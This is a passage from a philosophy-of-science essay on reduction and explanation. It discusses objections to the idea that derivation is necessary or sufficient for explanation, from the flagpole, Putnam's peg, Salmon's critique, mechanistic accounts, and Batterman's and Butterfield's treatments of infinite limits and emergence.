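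But such reductions are still worth examining, because the derivation can have gaps even when the theories share a vocabulary. In Nagel's own example, we can't derive the laws for bodies from the laws for single particles without adding a premise about how particles make up a body.

### Derivations that do not explain

The example of mass is a test of whether an explanation needs a derivation. Philosophers credit Sylvain Bromberger with the usual counterexample to a separate claim, that a derivation is enough for an explanation. When the Sun is about 37 degrees above the horizon, a vertical flagpole 12 metres high casts a shadow 16 metres long. The length of the shadow follows from the height of the pole, the angle of the Sun and the law that light travels in straight lines. But the height of the pole follows just as well from the length of the shadow, with the same angle and law. Both arguments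 have true premises that include a law, yet only the first explains its conclusion.

Hempel discussed a similar case in 1965. Using the law for a pendulum's period, we can derive the period from the length or the length from the period. He thought that our ordinary idea of explanation does not clearly settle whether the second derivation explains anything. Bas van Fraassen later argued that the direction of explanation depends on what the questioner wants to know. In his story, a man chooses the height of a tower so that its shadow will fall on a particular spot. Critics answered that the man's intention, not the shadow, explains the tower's height.

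Philip Kitcher replies that explanations are the derivations that belong to the most unified system, the one that covers the most facts with the fewest patterns of argument. Facts about how things were made account for the heights of all poles, including those that cast no shadow, so deriving heights from shadows would add a pattern without covering any more facts.

Kitcher's condition suits reductive explanation better than an appeal to causes would, because particles do not cause the body they form in the way a flagpole causes its shadow. If a pair of particles has a mass of 7 kilograms and one of them has a mass of 3, we can calculate that the other has a mass of 4, just as we can work out the value of an unknown resistor from a circuit. Kitcher could say that the laws for particles cover all bodies, whereas each calculation from whole to part starts from a whole that someone has already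 measured. His condition resembles Nagel's demand that a reduction connect laws that had seemed unrelated, and neither condition is part of logic.

Hüttemann and Love give the example of special relativity, whose equations would become Newton's if the speed of light c were infinite. But this does not explain why Newton's mechanics has been so successful, because c is a finite constant. Physicists also get Newton's equations by letting v/c, the ratio of an object's speed to the speed of light, approach zero. This does explain the success, because many real objects move much more slowly than light. The algebra is the same in both cases, because the factor γ contains only the ratio v/c, but only the second limit describes real circumstances.

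### Putnam's peg

In 1973 Hilary Putnam made a different objection to the idea that deducing something is enough to explain it. A square peg slightly less than an inch wide passes through a square hole an inch wide, but not through a round hole an inch across. The explanation is that the peg is rigid and measures about 1.4 inches from corner to corner. In principle, someone could also deduce the result from a description of every particle in the peg and the board. Putnam accepted this but denied that the deduction would explain the result, because it would hide the relevant facts among a great many irrelevant ones.

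He inferred that explanation is not transitive. Particle physics may explain why the peg is rigid, and its rigidity and shape explain why it does not fit, but it does not follow that particle physics explains why it does not fit. This would be a serious problem for anyone who hopes to reduce biology to physics by way of chemistry, since physics might explain chemistry, and chemistry biology, without physics explaining biology.

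The example works only against a badly organised derivation. A physicist could first derive the peg's rigidity from the forces between its atoms and then use geometry for the rest. The complete argument would still start from particles, but it would make the two facts that matter clear. Elliott Sober gave another reply in 1999, arguing that scientists want depth as well as breadth. The geometrical explanation also covers pegs made of other materials, while the particle explanation shows why this peg holds its shape. Which is better depends on what someone wants to know.

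Butterfield considers Sober's reply decisive against the wider argument that a property cannot be reduced if many different microscopic arrangements can produce it. The reply seems right about the peg, as far as it goes, but Sober concedes in it that validity alone does not make one derivation more illuminating than another.

### Explanations that are not arguments

Wesley Salmon rejected the assumption behind all these replies. In a 1977 essay, he called the belief that explanations are arguments a "third dogma" of empiricism and raised three difficulties for it.

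An irrelevant premise can leave an argument valid but still ruin it as an explanation. In a well-known example, someone casts a spell on some table salt and then puts it in water. All salt under a spell dissolves in water, so it follows that this salt will dissolve, but the spell has nothing to do with why it dissolves. Kitcher's condition rules out the explanation that cites the spell, because the law that all salt dissolves in water covers more facts with a simpler pattern.

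Salmon also pointed out that improbable events have explanations. Uranium-238 has a half-life of about 4.5 billion years, so a given nucleus has roughly one chance in 6.5 billion of decaying in any one year. When a nucleus decays, no true premises about its earlier state entail that it would, or even make it likely. Hempel had required that a statistical explanation make the event highly probable, but he withdrew this requirement in the 1970s. In 1978 Peter Railton kept a role for derivation by proposing that physicists deduce the probability of decay, rather than the decay itself, from quantum theory and then add that the nucleus did decay.

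Salmon's other difficulty is that a deduction can run backward in time. Astronomers can calculate a past eclipse from the present positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon, but those positions do not explain the eclipse. As with the flagpole, the deduction is valid in both directions.

These are strong objections to the claim that *every* explanation is a derivation. They matter less for reduction, because scientists usually want to reduce laws or stable values, such as the resistance of a circuit, not single chance events. The proportion of uranium nuclei that decay in a year can still follow from a theory of the nucleus.

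Philosophers of biology have raised a more direct objection. In a widely discussed account, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver argue that scientists explain a phenomenon by describing the mechanism that produces it: the parts, what each does and how they are organised. For example, when an electrical signal reaches the end of a nerve cell, calcium flows in and makes small sacs release a chemical, which crosses a narrow gap and acts on the next cell. Biologists regard this as an explanation of how nerve cells communicate, even when they cannot calculate how strongly the second cell will respond.

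Genetics does not fit Nagel's pattern well either. Hüttemann and Love report the argument that classical and molecular genetics describe different mechanisms. Classical geneticists study how chromosomes behave when egg and sperm cells form, while molecular geneticists study how cells use genes to make other molecules. If so, the task is not to derive the laws of one science from those of the other. Schaffner admitted in 1974 that his model was peripheral to what molecular geneticists did. Kaiser, in *Why It Is Time to Move Beyond Nagelian Reduction*, accepts that followers of Nagel can answer several of the standard objections, but she objects that theories and the logical relations between them are the wrong place to look for reduction in biology.

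One reply is that a description of a mechanism explains only because the parts behave regularly. Schaffner and Stuart Glennan called these regularities "laws of working". If sacs released their chemical at random, a list of the stages would not explain why one cell responds to another. Once we add the regularities, it follows that a signal will normally cross the gap. This shows that mechanisms and derivations are compatible, but it doesn't show that biologists had no explanation until they could state the regularities exactly. Similarly, the folding model of Birgy and colleagues explains much of why mutations in an enzyme interact, even though its predictions are only partly accurate.

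It seems we can partly understand how parts produce a whole without a full derivation. Mechanisms are weaker evidence against the view that a *complete* reductive explanation would allow a derivation, because biologists treat what they cannot predict as work still to do.

### Van Riel on what Nagel meant

Van Riel argues that Nagel's formal model of reduction does not match Nagel's own more careful remarks on the subject. On this reading, the model's well-known faults are a by-product of Nagel's background in logical empiricism. Logical empiricists preferred to treat questions about what things consist of as questions about how theories relate to each other.

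According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, van Riel doubts that "explaining a theory" means anything other than explaining it to a student. Nagel's examples suggest that he was interested in explaining the things that the reduced theory describes. Physiologists could explain headaches, for instance, even without a theory of headaches with laws to derive. The encyclopedia adds that this example looks like an explanation by mechanism, and that Nagel's first paper on reduction, from 1935, described reduction as a relation between things and what constitutes them.

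On this broader notion, a derivation is a way to show that facts about the parts account for the whole. In the parallel circuit, the resistance is low because the current has two paths, and the algebra shows how low it must be. This helps clarify why an incomplete derivation can still explain something and why some valid derivations explain nothing.

The reading fits Nagel's examples better than it fits his reply to the emergentists, which was mainly about what follows from a given theory. Van Riel may be right about what Nagel should have said, but Nagel used the narrower notion when he argued against Broad's view.

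### Explanations that need infinite systems

Robert Batterman has argued that some explanations in physics depend on systems with infinitely many particles. In thermodynamics, a phase transition such as boiling involves a jump in some quantity, or in the rate at which it changes. Statistical mechanics gives no exact jump for a finite system, because finitely many particles with finitely many states produce only smooth curves.

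In a toy model of a magnet, for example, N atomic magnets are locked together so that they all point up or all point down. In a magnetic field, their average direction is tanh(Nx), where +1 means up, −1 means down and x is the energy of one magnet in the field divided by the thermal energy. This curve is smooth for every finite N, but with 10²⁰ magnets it rises from −0.96 to 0.96 while x changes by only 4 × 10⁻²⁰. It jumps from −1 to +1 at x = 0 only if there are infinitely many magnets.

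Hüttemann and Love report Batterman's view that explanations of phase transitions need an infinite limit when that limit is singular, meaning that what happens at the limit differs in kind from what happens on the way to it. If he is right, the deducibility view has a problem. Hempel required the premises of an explanation to be true, but a kettle contains finitely many molecules, so a derivation that assumes infinitely many has a false premise.

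Butterfield answers that a weaker form of the new behaviour appears before the limit. No instrument could distinguish the curve for 10²⁰ magnets from a jump, and the curve follows from true premises about a finite system. Hüttemann and Love observe that the disagreement depends partly on what a reduction is for. Statistical mechanics can explain why thermodynamics is so successful with only a near-jump, but it needs the infinite limit to yield the equations of thermodynamics exactly.

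Butterfield's larger aim is to show that emergence and reduction can coexist. He calls a system's behaviour emergent if it is novel and robust compared with the behaviour of some other systems, such as its parts, and he treats reduction as deduction using suitable definitions. These seem to conflict, because a valid deduction adds no content to its premises. His solution is to take a limit before making the deduction, so that the deduced behaviour is novel compared with that of finite systems.

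One of his examples is a roulette wheel that Henri Poincaré analysed. The wheel has N pairs of red and black segments, all the same size, and nobody knows how likely the ball is to stop near any particular point. As N increases, the probability of red approaches one half, whatever smooth pattern of probabilities the ball follows. Suppose the chance of stopping near a point rises steadily from zero as we go once round the wheel, and that red comes first in each pair. The probability of red is then

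1/2 − 1/(4N).

With one pair of segments, the chance of the ball landing on one of the two colours is 0.25, but with 18 pairs, as on a real wheel, it is about 0.486. Equal chances are novel, since a wheel with two segments need not have them, and robust, since they do not depend on how the ball is thrown. They also follow from the mathematics.

*Appearing Out of Nowhere* (2014) concludes from such examples that emergence and reduction have no necessary connection. This does not refute Broad, who defined emergence as a failure of deduction, so that the two could not coexist. Butterfield accepts that the dispute is partly about words. He deliberately leaves open whether a deduction must explain its conclusion to count as a reduction.

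In the roulette example, the general derivation explains why the chances of red and black are nearly equal. The probability of stopping at a given point hardly changes across a narrow pair of segments, so red and black receive almost equal shares. A computer could add up the probabilities of the 18 red segments for one pattern and get 0.486, but that would not explain why other patterns give nearly the same answer.
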